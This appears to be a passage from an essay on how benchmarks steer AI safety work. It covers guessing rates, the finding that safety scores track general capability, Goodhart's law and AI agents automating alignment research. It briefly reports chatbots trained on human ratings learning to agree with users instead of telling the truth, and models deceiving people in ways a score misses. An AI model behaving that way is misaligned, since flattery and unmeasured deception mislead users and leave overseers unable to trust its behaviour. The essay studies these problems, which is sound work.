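These results show that a developer can build a strong model that rarely guesses, since Carbon led the company's general ranking in October. They also fit the diagnosis of Kalai and colleagues, because GPT-6.2 Astra came second in that ranking while guessing more often than not. They don't show that publishing the test changed anyone's behaviour. Google may have reduced guessing because of AA-Omniscience, because customers complained, or as a side effect of something else. Showing that the test was responsible would require a statement from the developers or scores from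 before and after they started paying attention to it. AA-Omniscience is also new, so its results are weak evidence of what would happen if the established benchmarks changed their scoring.

### Safety scores and general ability

A funder who wants safer AI also has to find a test that measures safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined benchmarks that researchers present as safety tests. They combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into a single score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, and checked how strongly the safety scores correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On such a benchmark, a company can report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model.

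If a safety score rises whenever models get bigger, a funder can't tell from the score whether anyone has worked on safety, which undermines the first premise of steering. Ren and colleagues recommend benchmarks whose scores do not simply follow general ability. Some dangers get worse as models improve, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, so a drop in measured risk on those tests would be much stronger evidence of deliberate safety work.

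However, a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer in that respect, even if its developers achieved this by making it more capable. The correlation between safety scores and general ability depends on what developers have already tried. If none of them has worked on a problem separately, general ability may be the only thing that makes their models' scores differ. And a low correlation doesn't show that a test measures safety, since random scores would have a low correlation too.

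Lotfi and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that people disagree about what counts as safe or fair, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is judging. Some reasonable definitions of fairness also can't all hold at once. Researchers have had decades to learn how capability benchmarks relate to real progress but have no such experience with safety, so they could settle on a convenient measure before they know whether it is a good one. Sühr and colleagues, in a separate *Position* paper, make a similar point about giving AI systems human personality tests, which they compare to using a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm.

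Nguyen describes one possible result, known as Goodhart's law: once people optimise a measure, it can stop tracking what they wanted. For example, some chatbots trained partly on human ratings have learned to agree with users instead of telling them the truth. Lotfi and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring safety, but to validate measures before making them the main way to judge work. That seems right, though a government that needs rules this year may have to use imperfect measures.

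### When AI agents do the research

AI systems can now do part of this work, which makes the choice of measures more important. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models. These included deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that once someone has turned a failure into a score, a laboratory can assign agents to it instead of having to persuade researchers to work on it. It is weaker evidence that the methods reduce these failures in real use, where a model may deceive people in ways the score doesn't cover.

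The same month, Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* tested a different skill, judging which of two proposals for safety research was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50% with a standard error of about 5 points, so the model was only about two standard errors above chance. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models, two of which scored near chance and one below it.

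Human experts do better, but at 77% they too disagree fairly often about which research is worth doing. An agent trying to reduce sycophancy can test a hundred ideas and keep whichever lowers the score. Deciding whether sycophancy is the right problem, or whether the test measures it properly, requires the kind of judgement on which these models did little better than chance. For now, laboratories can hand over much of the work of improving a score, but people still have to decide what to measure.
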